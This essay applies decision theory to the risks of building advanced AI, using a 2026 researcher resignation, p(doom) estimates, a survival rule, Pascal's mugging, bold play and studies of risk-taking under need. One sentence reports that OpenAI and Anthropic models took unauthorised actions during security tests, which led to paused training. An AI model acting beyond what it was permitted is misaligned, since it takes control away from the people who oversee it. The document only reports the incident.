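# How the Perceived Probability of Catastrophe Changes Acceptable Risk-Taking in AI Development

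## Two probabilities that pull in opposite directions

People accept more dangerous actions when they think disaster is likely anyway. A patient with terminal cancer may sensibly agree to a drug that no doctor would give to somebody with a cold. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, can help determine when this shift makes sense, and psychologists and economists have studied whether people make it. The question has become practical in artificial intelligence. Some of the people who build the most capable AI models think the technology could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control by humanity, and some of them defend building it as the less dangerous course.

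### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models). He had worked on model training for three years, first at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, and then at Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Gambling with our lives* that Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. In posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives admit this fear in private but use milder words with the press. Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Coxon denied this. According to Axios'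 *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his equity in the company would have vested.

The reply from inside Anthropic drew as much attention as the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to have one. The estimate was his own, not the company's, and *AI could kill all humans* (Financial Express) notes that he called the risk from present models low.

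Meanwhile, AI companies kept training more powerful models, though there were also signs of slowing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than any it had released. Nolan also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during security tests. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, to improve security and alignment, though the company still intended to train it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*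 (2026) reproduces his post.

An article in Down To Earth attributes the companies' persistence to the expected benefits, the need to build a dangerous system before anyone can learn to make it safe, and above all the race with rivals. The case is puzzling because the two sides disagree so little about the danger. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, yet Coxon left because of the danger and Amodei kept building, more slowly. "The danger is great, so be careful" and "the danger is great, so take chances" both sound like common sense, but they seem to contradict each other.

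### The same jump from two houses

Suppose a woman at a third-floor window has a 5% chance of dying if she jumps. If the house is safe, she would be foolish to jump. But if the house is on fire, the stairs are gone, and she has a 40% chance of dying if she stays, she should jump right away.

The jump is equally dangerous in both houses, but the danger of staying differs. When somebody shouts "it's dangerous!", she needs to know whether they mean the jump or the fire, because the first is a reason to stay and the second is a reason to go. The two pieces of common sense about AI also refer to different dangers. Advice to be careful is about the probability that an action causes a catastrophe, while advice to take chances is about the probability that a catastrophe happens without that action.

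Three quantities describe her position. The baseline risk, q, is the probability of catastrophe if she does not act, which is 0.4 in the burning house and practically zero in the safe one. The added risk, a, is the probability that the action itself causes a catastrophe, which is 0.05 in both houses. The risk reduction, r, is the fraction of the baseline risk that the action removes if it does no harm itself. For the jump, r is 1, because if she lands alive she has escaped the fire. Many actions remove only part of the baseline risk. If she could climb onto a balcony where the smoke is half as deadly, r would be 0.5, and her risk from the fire would fall from 40% to 20%, provided the balcony holds.

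A high q supports an action only if r is above zero, a condition that is easy to overlook. An approaching asteroid makes the baseline risk very high, but that is no reason to jump out of a window, because jumping would not help.

Public statements about AI fit these letters fairly well. Amodei was making a claim about q when he argued in the CNN interview, quoted in Mint's *World has to work together*, that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology and make the probability of things going wrong very high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* addresses a when it says that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, might increase the risk that humans lose control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described both dangers, writing that not building AI forgoes its benefits or hands the technology to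 authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the theory on which he helped to found Anthropic, which was that a company that built carefully, and drew others into doing the same, could lower the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. This is true only if r is large enough to make up for a.

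Coxon's objection also fits this scheme. He called the strategy a "hubristic gamble" and, according to the summary in Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, argued that anyone who wants to compress the timeline for alignment should first be far more certain that no safer path exists. In the burning house, he would be asking whether anyone has looked for a safer exit. A high q means that staying put is bad, but it doesn't settle which way out is best. Coxon's alternative was for companies to agree to slow down, perhaps with a temporary ban on making models more capable.

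### Whose action, and compared with what

The values of the variables depend on the decision being made, and in AI that decision differs from speaker to speaker. Hubinger's figure, taken as 10% for simplicity, can be read as a forecast for the world on its current course.

For a government considering a ban, the action is the ban, so the 10% is the baseline risk. The added risk is the chance that the ban itself causes a catastrophe, for instance by driving the work into secret laboratories. For a single company deciding whether to train its next model, the baseline is the risk that remains if it abstains and its rivals carry on. That might be a little under 10%, or a little over if the company is right that its participation reduces the risk. Humanity as a whole has no rivals when it decides whether to build such systems at all, so the baseline includes only the catastrophes that would happen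 without advanced AI, and nearly all of the 10% becomes part of a.

So one person's estimate can be an argument for a drastic ban and also part of an argument for building AI. People who quote it at each other may agree about the number but assume different risks from not building. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept that risk from an aeroplane, but a passenger can stay on the ground, where the baseline risk is close to nothing. The comparison works if not building AI is similarly safe, which is disputed.

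### Expected value, utility, risk aversion and variance

Decision theorists compare uncertain options by their expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up. A coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £50, which is half of £100 plus half of nothing. The same arithmetic works for lives. If a hundred people each stood at a window like the one above, on average 40 would die if they all stayed and five would die if they all jumped.

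A gain of £100 means more to somebody with nothing than to a millionaire, so economists average utility, a number for how good a result is for a person, instead of money. Suppose a penniless man's utility is the square root of the pounds he ends up with. The coin toss for £100 or nothing gives him a utility of either 10 or 0, so its expected utility is 5. A certain £36 gives him a utility of 6, so he should take it, even though the toss is worth £50 on average.

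This man is risk-averse, meaning he prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same expected value. He will even accept a smaller sum, and the less he will accept, the more risk-averse he is. A certain £25 has a utility of 5, the same as the toss, so he would give up as much as £25 of the £50 average payment to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, would not sell the toss for less than £50.

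Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around their average. It is the average of the squared distances between each result and that average. A coin toss that pays £40 or £60 has a variance of 100, because both results lie £10 from the average of £50. The toss for £100 or nothing has the same average and a variance of 2,500. A risk-averse person would choose the first toss.

Even the most risk-averse person would jump from the burning house, because when the only possible results are life and death, expected utility is highest wherever the probability of living is highest. The woman who jumps has therefore not become a gambler, and fear has not made her less risk-averse. Jumping also lowers the variance. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the variance is 0.24 for staying and about 0.05 for jumping. Jumping looks daring only in comparison with standing in a safe room,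 which is not one of her options.

Attitudes to risk start to matter when there are more than two possible outcomes, as there are with AI. It could cure diseases and create great wealth, cause extinction, or lead to any of many mixed, more ordinary outcomes in between.

### What people accept, and what they believe

"Acceptable risk" can mean the highest risk a person does accept (the descriptive sense) or the highest risk they may rightly accept (the normative sense). An experimenter can find out the first by watching or asking. A woman who freezes at the window has accepted a 40% risk of death in the descriptive sense, but that doesn't make 40% a reasonable risk when she could have taken a 5% one. Similarly, AI researchers' decision to keep working at a stated risk of 10% is evidence of what they accept, but it does not settle whether they may rightly take that risk.

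A perceived probability is the chance that a decision-maker assigns to an outcome, whether or not it is well founded. Suppose a man wakes to the smell of smoke, concludes that the house is burning down, jumps out of a window, and breaks his neck. The smoke came from a toaster. Jumping made sense given what he believed, and his mistake was the belief itself. We need his perceived probability to predict whether he will jump, but to judge whether he should, we also need to know what grounds he had for it.

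Overestimating the danger of the jump makes a person too timid, while overestimating the danger of the fire makes a person too bold. Assuming the worst is therefore cautious when estimating a but can be reckless when estimating q.

Writers disagree about how well founded the AI figures are. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating a 10% probability suggests an expertise nobody has, because no one has observed an extinction caused by AI. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, is milder, arguing that analysis is possible without a historical record but that a credible forecast needs a clearly defined event, openly stated assumptions, and an account of which observations would change it.

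### What p(doom) leaves out

Few published numbers meet that standard. They are usually called p(doom), short for the probability of doom, but people use the term for quite different events. Hubinger's figure was for the death of all humans within ten years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. When Amodei had to give his p(doom) on stage, he answered 25%, but for things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), which could still leave most people alive. The essay *varieties of doom* sorts the possibilities into seven layers, the outermost being a world in which machines satisfy every human desire better than other humans can. Its author declined to state any p(doom) in public before explaining how the layers differ morally.

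Wording alone may change the answers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% probability to extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10% when the question specified that humanity lost control of the systems. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the first question covered such an outcome from AI however it came about.

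More seriously, a bare p(doom) omits what the forecaster assumes developers and governments will do, and every forecast about AI depends on such an assumption. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, was unusually explicit. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That is a very high conditional probability, but someone who thinks people will not build it that way can still have a low p(doom). In his November essay, Amodei similarly rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.

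Two people can give the same p(doom) and still disagree about whether coordination would help, if neither states what they assume the companies will do. Anna thinks that catastrophe has a probability of 20% if the companies race and 4% if they coordinate, and she considers the two equally likely, so her p(doom) is 12%. Ben thinks that the probability is 12% whatever the companies do. Anna's estimates give her strong grounds for pressing the companies to coordinate, while Ben's gives him none. Hubinger included both an event and a deadline in his post, which most such statements don't, but he did not say what he expected the companies to do in the meantime.

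## How much added danger a bad baseline can justify

A forecast of catastrophe gives the woman at the window only q. She also needs a and r, and a way to combine the three.

### The survival rule

If she stays, her probability of survival is 1 − q. If she acts, she has to get through two dangers. The action must not kill her, which has a probability of 1 − a. Then she has to survive what is left of the original danger. The action removes a fraction r of it, which leaves a risk of q(1 − r), so she survives this part with a probability of 1 − q(1 − r). Her overall chance if she acts is the product:

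(1 − a)(1 − q(1 − r))

Acting is better than staying if this product is larger than 1 − q. Dividing both sides by 1 − q(1 − r) gives 1 − a > (1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − r)), and solving for a gives the survival rule:

a < qr / (1 − q(1 − r))

On the balcony where the smoke is half as deadly, q is 0.4 and r is 0.5, so the limit on a is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. If the balcony has a 10% chance of collapsing, her chance of surviving there is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, compared with 60% indoors. A 30% chance of collapse lowers it to 56%, so she should stay indoors.

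The highest added risk worth taking varies with q and r as follows:

| Baseline risk (q) | r = 100% | r = 50% | r = 1% | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 1% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8% | 0 |

If an action removes none of the baseline danger (r = 0), as with jumping out of a window to escape an asteroid, no baseline justifies any added risk. A high baseline probability of catastrophe (q) justifies more added risk only to the extent that the action reduces the danger. Someone who puts q at 90% but can remove only 0.6% of the danger may add a risk of about 5%, which is no more than someone may add who puts q at 10% and can halve the danger.

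The limit rises steeply as q nears 100% because a person in a very bad position has little chance of survival to lose. At a q of 99%, an action with an r of 1% lowers the risk only to about 98%, but that doubles her chance of survival from 1% to about 2%, so she may accept an almost 50% chance that the action kills her. Even an action chosen for its high variance justifies added danger only if the chance of extreme luck raises r above zero.

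The formula holds if the two dangers are independent, meaning that the balcony is as likely to collapse in a fire she would have survived as in one that would have killed her. That may not be true of AI. If a careful company loses control of its model because alignment is extremely hard, its rivals would probably have lost control of theirs too. Failures that happen only where catastrophe would have happened anyway don't lower the chance of survival, so a company whose failures were all of this kind could exceed the limit. If an action instead fails only where everything would otherwise have gone well, each percentage point of a lowers the chance of survival by a full point, and the limit falls to q times r. When q and r are both one half, the limit is 25% instead of 33%.

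Applying one fixed risk limit to each of a series of actions is also unsafe. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the release of a powerful AI model to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers' baseline risk is close to zero, so they should refuse. Häggström then supposes that a company accepts a 2% chance of destroying the world when it releases a model. The same allowance would presumably cover its next model and every rival's models, and after a few dozen releases (35, at 2% each) humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

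Recalculating q each time helps, because halving a baseline of 10% justifies up to 5.3% of added risk, but halving it again, from 5%, justifies only 2.6%. If each release makes the next one nearly inevitable, it is better to judge the whole series as a single action with a single a.

### A likely disaster and an unlikely rescuer

People who argue about whether AI safety work is worthwhile often quote q when they disagree about r. Sceptics call such work a "Pascal's mugging", a demand that rests on a tiny probability of something enormous. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the original case in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill more people than anyone could write down in ordinary digits. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of threatened deaths is so large that paying seems to have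 the higher expected value.

A common answer to the sceptics is that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, for example, observes that a 10% chance of human extinction is a normal probability, of the sort people reason about all the time.

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) rejects this answer with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he can, but he reminds you that ten bajillion people await the result. When you say that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

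The stranger's reply doesn't justify handing over a wallet, because it gives a value for q when the doubt was about r, the chance that the action helps. When q is 50%, the survival rule limits the added danger to r / (1 + r), which is almost equal to r when r is small. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of helping therefore justifies about a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

Thornley thinks the charge doesn't apply to AI safety, because a typical reader is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies and could influence someone who influences them. This is a weak argument for a large r. Most people are about that close to a president, many of them want opposite things, and a chance can be very small without being astronomically small. One commenter asked for an actual estimate that accounted for everyone else working on the problem.

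Another commenter defended the answer that Thornley attacks, writing that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what a society or a government should do, and assume that a society could greatly reduce the risk. The exchange ended in agreement that this assumption is safe for the world or the United States government but much too doubtful for an individual. The difference affects how much danger each may add. If q is 10%, a government that can halve the risk may add as much as 5%, while a researcher who can remove a millionth of it may add about one part in nine million.

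Many people in AI safety believe that some respected projects in the field raise the probability of doom, though they disagree about which ones. This matters because when a researcher's r is very small, even a very small a can make their work do more harm than good.

Acting can still be worthwhile when r is tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* defends acting on chances as low as one in a million, and gives airline pilots as one example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, yet pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. This preparation easily passes the survival rule because it is practically harmless.

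Small chances also add up. The same essay gives a rough estimate of 8 in a million for the risk of serious injury from crossing a road without looking. Someone who judged each crossing separately could decide every time that looking wasn't worth the trouble, but at one crossing a day for 70 years the risk comes to nearly one in five. A commenter on Thornley's post made the same point about the alley. If the stranger offered a great many bargains, each negligible but together certain to change many fates, refusing every one as negligible would send everyone to hell.

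### When the exact probability matters

If the answer depends so heavily on r, an accurate q may be unnecessary. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a probability above 1% is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, and that researchers should try as many projects as they can whether the figure is 1% or 99%. A commenter who works on setting priorities strongly disagreed, because whether an intervention does good or harm can depend on the figure. For example, companies and governments that consider racing to build advanced AI have to compare the danger of an accident with the danger of somebody else misusing the technology.

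The disagreement mostly disappears once harmless projects are separated from dangerous ones. Turned round, the survival rule gives the lowest baseline at which an action is worth its danger:

q > a / (a + r − ar)

If a project adds no danger of its own (a = 0), the minimum q is zero, and any benefit raises the chance of survival whether q is 1% or 99%. But an action that halves the risk and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself is worth taking only if q is above about 18%, so someone who puts q at 50% should go ahead and someone who puts it at 10% should not.

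In the comments, the essay's author added that lowering the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would make the expected value of the future ten times as high. This is true only of the fall from 99%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The fall from 10% raises it only from 90% to 99%. Both changes add nine percentage points of survival, but they justify up to about 9% added danger when the baseline is 10% and up to 90% when it is 99%.

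### The climb to Armageddon

At a baseline of 100%, the limit on *a* also reaches 100% as long as *r* is above zero, so a doomed person should try anything that might help. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) start from a similar-sounding premise in *AI Safety* but argue that if an AI failure is certain, safety measures may only make it worse.

They imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so instead of breaking a few bones she may die. It would be wrong to give it to her. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

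1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common Decency: if we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

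It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of failing each year, so that its first failure comes in year five on average. A measure that cuts the chance to 10% moves the average to year ten, giving the system five more years to grow powerful. Cappelen and colleagues exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't obviously make them more dangerous over time.

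Certain failure, however, is much less severe than certain catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count any event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths as a failure. Their climber would survive a fall from four feet, so her baseline risk of death is close to zero and the chalk puts her life in danger. The survival rule therefore gives the same verdict as the philosophers do. If a fall from either height would kill her, the chalk would do her no harm.

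Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. They have to hold that safety can improve faster than danger grows, because if safety measures only make disasters rarer, a disaster comes later, when AI is more powerful. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, a failure is more likely than not within 69 years and practically certain in the long run. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the probability that AI ever fails is only about 19%.

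Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep up such progress, because every safeguard depends on fallible programmers, regulators or off-switches, which limits its reliability. Safety also requires a precision that destruction doesn't. AI could help build the safeguards, but the same abilities could do harm, and a short period in which harm got ahead would be enough for catastrophe. They also reject the argument that even a very small chance of success would justify the effort, since the damage from failure may exceed the benefit of success. These arguments make perfect safety look unlikely, but the premise requires failure to be certain. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention that very powerful AI might prove impossible, or that people might choose not to build it.

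**Getting Worse.** A net below the cliff would not stop the climber from falling, but it would make the height matter less. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They even concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because she could grab them on the way down. But they worry that measures that reduce the damage from failures may also make the timing of failures more variable. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the years before failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average date is the same but the average damage is 41 units. Cappelen and colleagues offer no evidence that real measures make the timing more variable.

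The premise also requires the potential damage to keep growing. Once an AI system can kill everyone, more power can't raise the death toll, and a later failure at least gives people more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI might do something worse than kill people, such as torture them forever.

Their example of a terrorist is a stronger objection to the premise. He plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, yet lowers the total from 432,000 deaths to 430,000. Getting Worse fails here, because the size of the first disaster is a poor guide to how bad the world will be. They treat the example as an objection to Comparison instead, but Comparison remains true, since the first disaster is bigger. They reply that the later attacks may not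 be certain, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI which seems safe could attract money and bring the final disaster forward, but they admit that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

An early AI accident helps only if people then stop developing AI, and disasters have ended some technologies but not others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories* that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, whereas cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. They expect that small AI accidents are likely but won't persuade people to stop, because people will be tempted to blame human error or to fix one feature and carry on. A defender of safety measures could even argue that only a large first disaster would make humanity stop for good. Cappelen, Dever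 and Hawthorne call this hope somewhat naive but have no conclusive argument against it.

**Comparison.** There is some support for the idea that people take more risks when they are given more safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats an old observation that drivers who wear seatbelts may drive more riskily until they are back at the level of risk they tolerate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) mathematically models a regulator that sets minimum safety standards for the companies that create general-purpose AI, the specialists who adapt it, or both. In the model, weak regulation can backfire, but suitable standards for both groups raise safety and performance above their unregulated levels. Comparison would lead us to expect the gain in performance. Whether the gain in safety offsets the added danger from higher performance depends on how fast the damage from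 a failure grows with performance, so the model gives no general reason to withhold safety measures.

The premise that safety measures help AI become more powerful before it fails is plainly false of a halt, which is closer to calling the climber down. A reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected online that safety advocates mainly ask for a pause or a halt, which the story of the climber fits very badly.

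Some moral philosophers would deny the Common Decency premise, for example because a person may have to keep a promise even when breaking it would turn out better. Cappelen and colleagues think this is a bit desperate as a way to escape their argument, and they are probably right, since a promise has little to do with whether AI safety measures work. They leave open the more relevant question of whether anyone knows enough about future AI to say which choice should be expected to go worse. They also leave open what governments should do if the argument is sound, and list a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possibility.

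## Taking chances when ordinary effort will not be enough

The survival rule counts only an action's effect on the chance of survival, not on the average result. Usually the two improve together, but they may not when someone has to reach a critical threshold, a level below which all outcomes are about equally bad. The plan with the worse average may then be their best choice.

Suppose a charity will lose its building unless it raises £100,000 by Friday, and has to return every donation if it falls short. It can write to its regular donors, which brings in £90,000 on average with a spread of £5,000. Or it can hold a concert, which brings in £80,000 on average with a spread of £20,000. The spread here is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the takings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of success depends on how many standard deviations the target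 lies above the average:

z = (target − average) / spread

For the letters, z is 2, and a result at least that far above the average happens about 2% of the time. For the concert, z is 1, which gives a 16% chance of raising enough. The concert raises £10,000 less on average but is about seven times as likely to save the building. If the price of the building drops to £70,000, the letters become the better choice, because they are practically certain to raise enough, while the concert falls short 31% of the time.

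*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) gives the general argument. If the average outcome stays the same, a wider spread of outcomes reduces the number of standard deviations between the average and the target. This helps people whose target is above their average, because it is easier to reach, but hurts people whose target is below their average, because that distance was their safety margin.

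With a bell curve, a wider spread alone never raises the chance of success to 50% for somebody who is behind, and it helps very little if they are a long way behind. If the charity needed £200,000, the concert would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of raising it, and it would hardly matter which plan the charity chose.

Being slightly behind does not justify the risky plan either, if that plan has a lower average. At a target of £92,000, both plans fall short on average, but the letters still reach it 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the concert. The concert becomes the better choice only when the target passes about £93,300.

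### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a related result about casinos. Suppose a woman has £100, needs £200 tonight, and can get it only by making even-money bets that she wins 45% of the time. If she stakes everything at once, her chance is 45%. She could also make smaller bets of equal size until she has either £200 or nothing. A formula in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* then gives her chance as

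1 / (1 + (0.55 / 0.45)ⁿ)

where n is the number of bets that her £100 would cover. The results for this game, and for one that she wins 55% of the time, are as follows:

| Size of each bet | Chance of doubling if she wins 45% of bets | Chance of doubling if she wins 55% of bets |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 45% | 55% |
| £50 | 40% | 60% |
| £10 | 12% | 88% |
| £1 | about 1 in 500 million | practically certain |

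Small bets do so badly in the unfavourable game because the casino keeps, on average, 10p of every pound she stakes. A single £100 bet costs her £10 on average. With £1 bets, she would play about a thousand times before the end, staking about £1,000 in total, and the casino's average share of that is the entire £100 she started with.

Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With £150 she would bet £50 and, if she lost, stake the remaining £100, which gives her about a 70% chance of reaching the target. With £50 she would need to win twice in a row, which has a 20% chance.

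Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play in an unfavourable game, under conditions that Schweinsberg (2018) sets out in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Every bet must have the same chance of winning, regardless of earlier results. The player may stake as much of her money as she likes, and she cares only about reaching the target eventually. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) note in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* that betting the minimum is best in a favourable game, but only if there is no time limit. A player with a 55% chance of winning each bet who has to double her money before the casino closes in one minute should still stake everything.

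A limit on the size of bets can also make bold play a mistake. Suppose the woman has £49, needs £100, and may bet at most £30 at a time. If she bets £30 and loses, she has £19, and three wins in a row take her to £38, £68 and £98, which is £2 short. If she bets £29 and loses, the same three wins take her from £20 to £40, £70 and exactly £100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller bet is better. Schweinsberg proved that for many betting limits, bold play is not the best strategy at any win probability below one half. Even a desperate player should therefore consider where a loss would leave her.

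Real gamblers in unfamiliar situations don't know their odds. In *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974) found strategies that come close to the best possible result whatever the chance of winning, so a gambler can do nearly as well without knowing the odds. But their player faces the same odds on every bet and knows exactly how much she needs. Dubins showed that bold play can fail if the odds change with how much money the player has.

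### The energy-budget rule

A small bird in winter can't feed at night, so by dusk it needs enough energy to last until morning. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens worked out how such a bird should choose between two feeding places with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. It should choose the steady place if it expects to have enough energy by dusk, and the variable one if it expects to fall short. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

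Whether a hungry animal should take risks depends on whether it can expect to meet its needs in the time left. Suppose a bird has 2 units of energy, needs 10 by dusk, and gains 3 an hour on average. With four hours of daylight left, it expects to reach 14 and should play safe despite its low reserves. With one hour left, it expects to reach only 5 and should take risks. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, criticise writers who treat low reserves as a sufficient reason for risk.

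The evidence that animals follow the rule is mixed. Early experiments supported it, but Houston and Rosenström cite a later count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between caution and risk. Lim and colleagues defend the rule by noting that negative results come disproportionately from larger species, which can survive a night with little food. They also argue that when an animal is far above or below the threshold, its choice makes almost no difference to its survival, so natural selection would have done little to refine that choice. Both points are reasonable, but the second could be used to explain away nearly any failed prediction unless the experimenter measures how close the animal was to starving.

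Animals' behavior after bad luck is a harder problem for the rule. A bird that has to gamble and gets a poor result is even further behind, so it should keep gambling. But Houston and Rosenström point out that monkeys and people often leave the variable option after a loss.

They also discuss dangers the animal can't influence, such as disease. If the animal only has to avoid starvation, and the danger of disease is the same wherever it feeds, disease doesn't change the best choice. But if it could also gain something before it dies, such as a chance to reproduce, the likelihood that it won't survive until tomorrow can justify taking a risk today. Similarly, an approaching asteroid would be a reason to try to climb a dangerous mountain this year.

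### The desperation threshold

Poor people seem to be both more cautious and more reckless than rich people. *The desperation threshold*, a doctoral thesis (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), cites a sample of 17,000 Swedes in which those with less money were less likely to put their savings into risky assets such as shares. Yet in American states with lotteries, the average adult spends $600 a year on tickets in the poorest 1% of postal areas and $150 in the richest 1%.

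The desperation threshold model is an attempt to explain both facts. In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (2026), de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle start by observing that some basic needs can't be partly met. A tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still lose the home. Utility therefore falls steeply, like a cliff, around the point where a person can only just meet basic needs. Below the cliff is a "rock bottom", where losing more money makes little difference.

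One version of the curve is U(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the person's resources and the threshold is at zero, with x/50 added above the threshold because additional resources still have some value there. A coin toss to win or lose two units of resources is attractive to a person at −2, who would gain 0.38 units of utility by winning and lose 0.10 by losing. A person at +2 should refuse the same toss, because they would gain 0.14 by winning and lose 0.42 by losing. The two people have the same utility function and differ only in their resources. A football team that is a goal down at the end of a knockout match sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason, since losing 2–0 is hardly worse than losing 1–0.

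Almost all laboratory experiments support the model. In one, 115 Canadian students gathered imaginary apples and needed a minimum number to "survive the week" and earn $2. The less likely a tree with a steady yield was to provide that minimum, the more often they chose one with a variable yield. In a later experiment, need had a larger effect than whether the options were worded as losses or gains. But the experimenter told these players exactly where the threshold was, whereas people outside the laboratory have to judge for themselves how much they need.

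De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, therefore looked for the pattern in ordinary life. They used a year of monthly surveys of 472 adults, 240 in the UK and 232 in France. Each month, participants answered seven questions about whether they would prefer a 50% chance of €800 or a certain sum, which ranged from €100 to €700. A risk-neutral person would prefer the gamble to a certain €300 but not to a certain €500. On average, participants preferred the gamble in only 2.3 of the seven choices.

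The survey measured resources objectively by comparing household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. It also measured them subjectively by combining people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work. If the model is right, willingness to gamble should follow a V-shape, falling as resources shrink towards the threshold and rising again below it.

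The results only partly confirmed this. For subjective resources, Du Buisson de Courson reports a statistically significant V-shape when the analysis fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point, but the shape did not appear clearly when the analysis fitted a smooth curve. For objective resources, the apparent rise in risk-taking at the bottom was too uncertain to count as evidence. Even in the test that found a V-shape, the evidence for desperate risk-taking comes from the 3.9% of answers below the turning point, fewer than 200 of almost 4,900.

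The evidence that poor people differ more from each other was much stronger. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest subjective resources, 12% came from people who took more than four of the seven gambles, which means they preferred a 50% chance of €800 to a certain €500. That was twice the share in the whole sample. Another 24% came from people who refused every gamble, compared with 17% overall. By the objective measure, 35% of the poorest refused every gamble, while the increase in extreme risk-taking was too small to be significant. Poorer people were therefore more cautious on average, although a minority took extreme risks.

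None of this proves that need causes gambling. People who enjoy risk may have become poor by taking it, and someone panicking for another reason may report both a worse financial position and more willingness to gamble. The sample also over-represented people with low incomes, and nobody actually received the €800.

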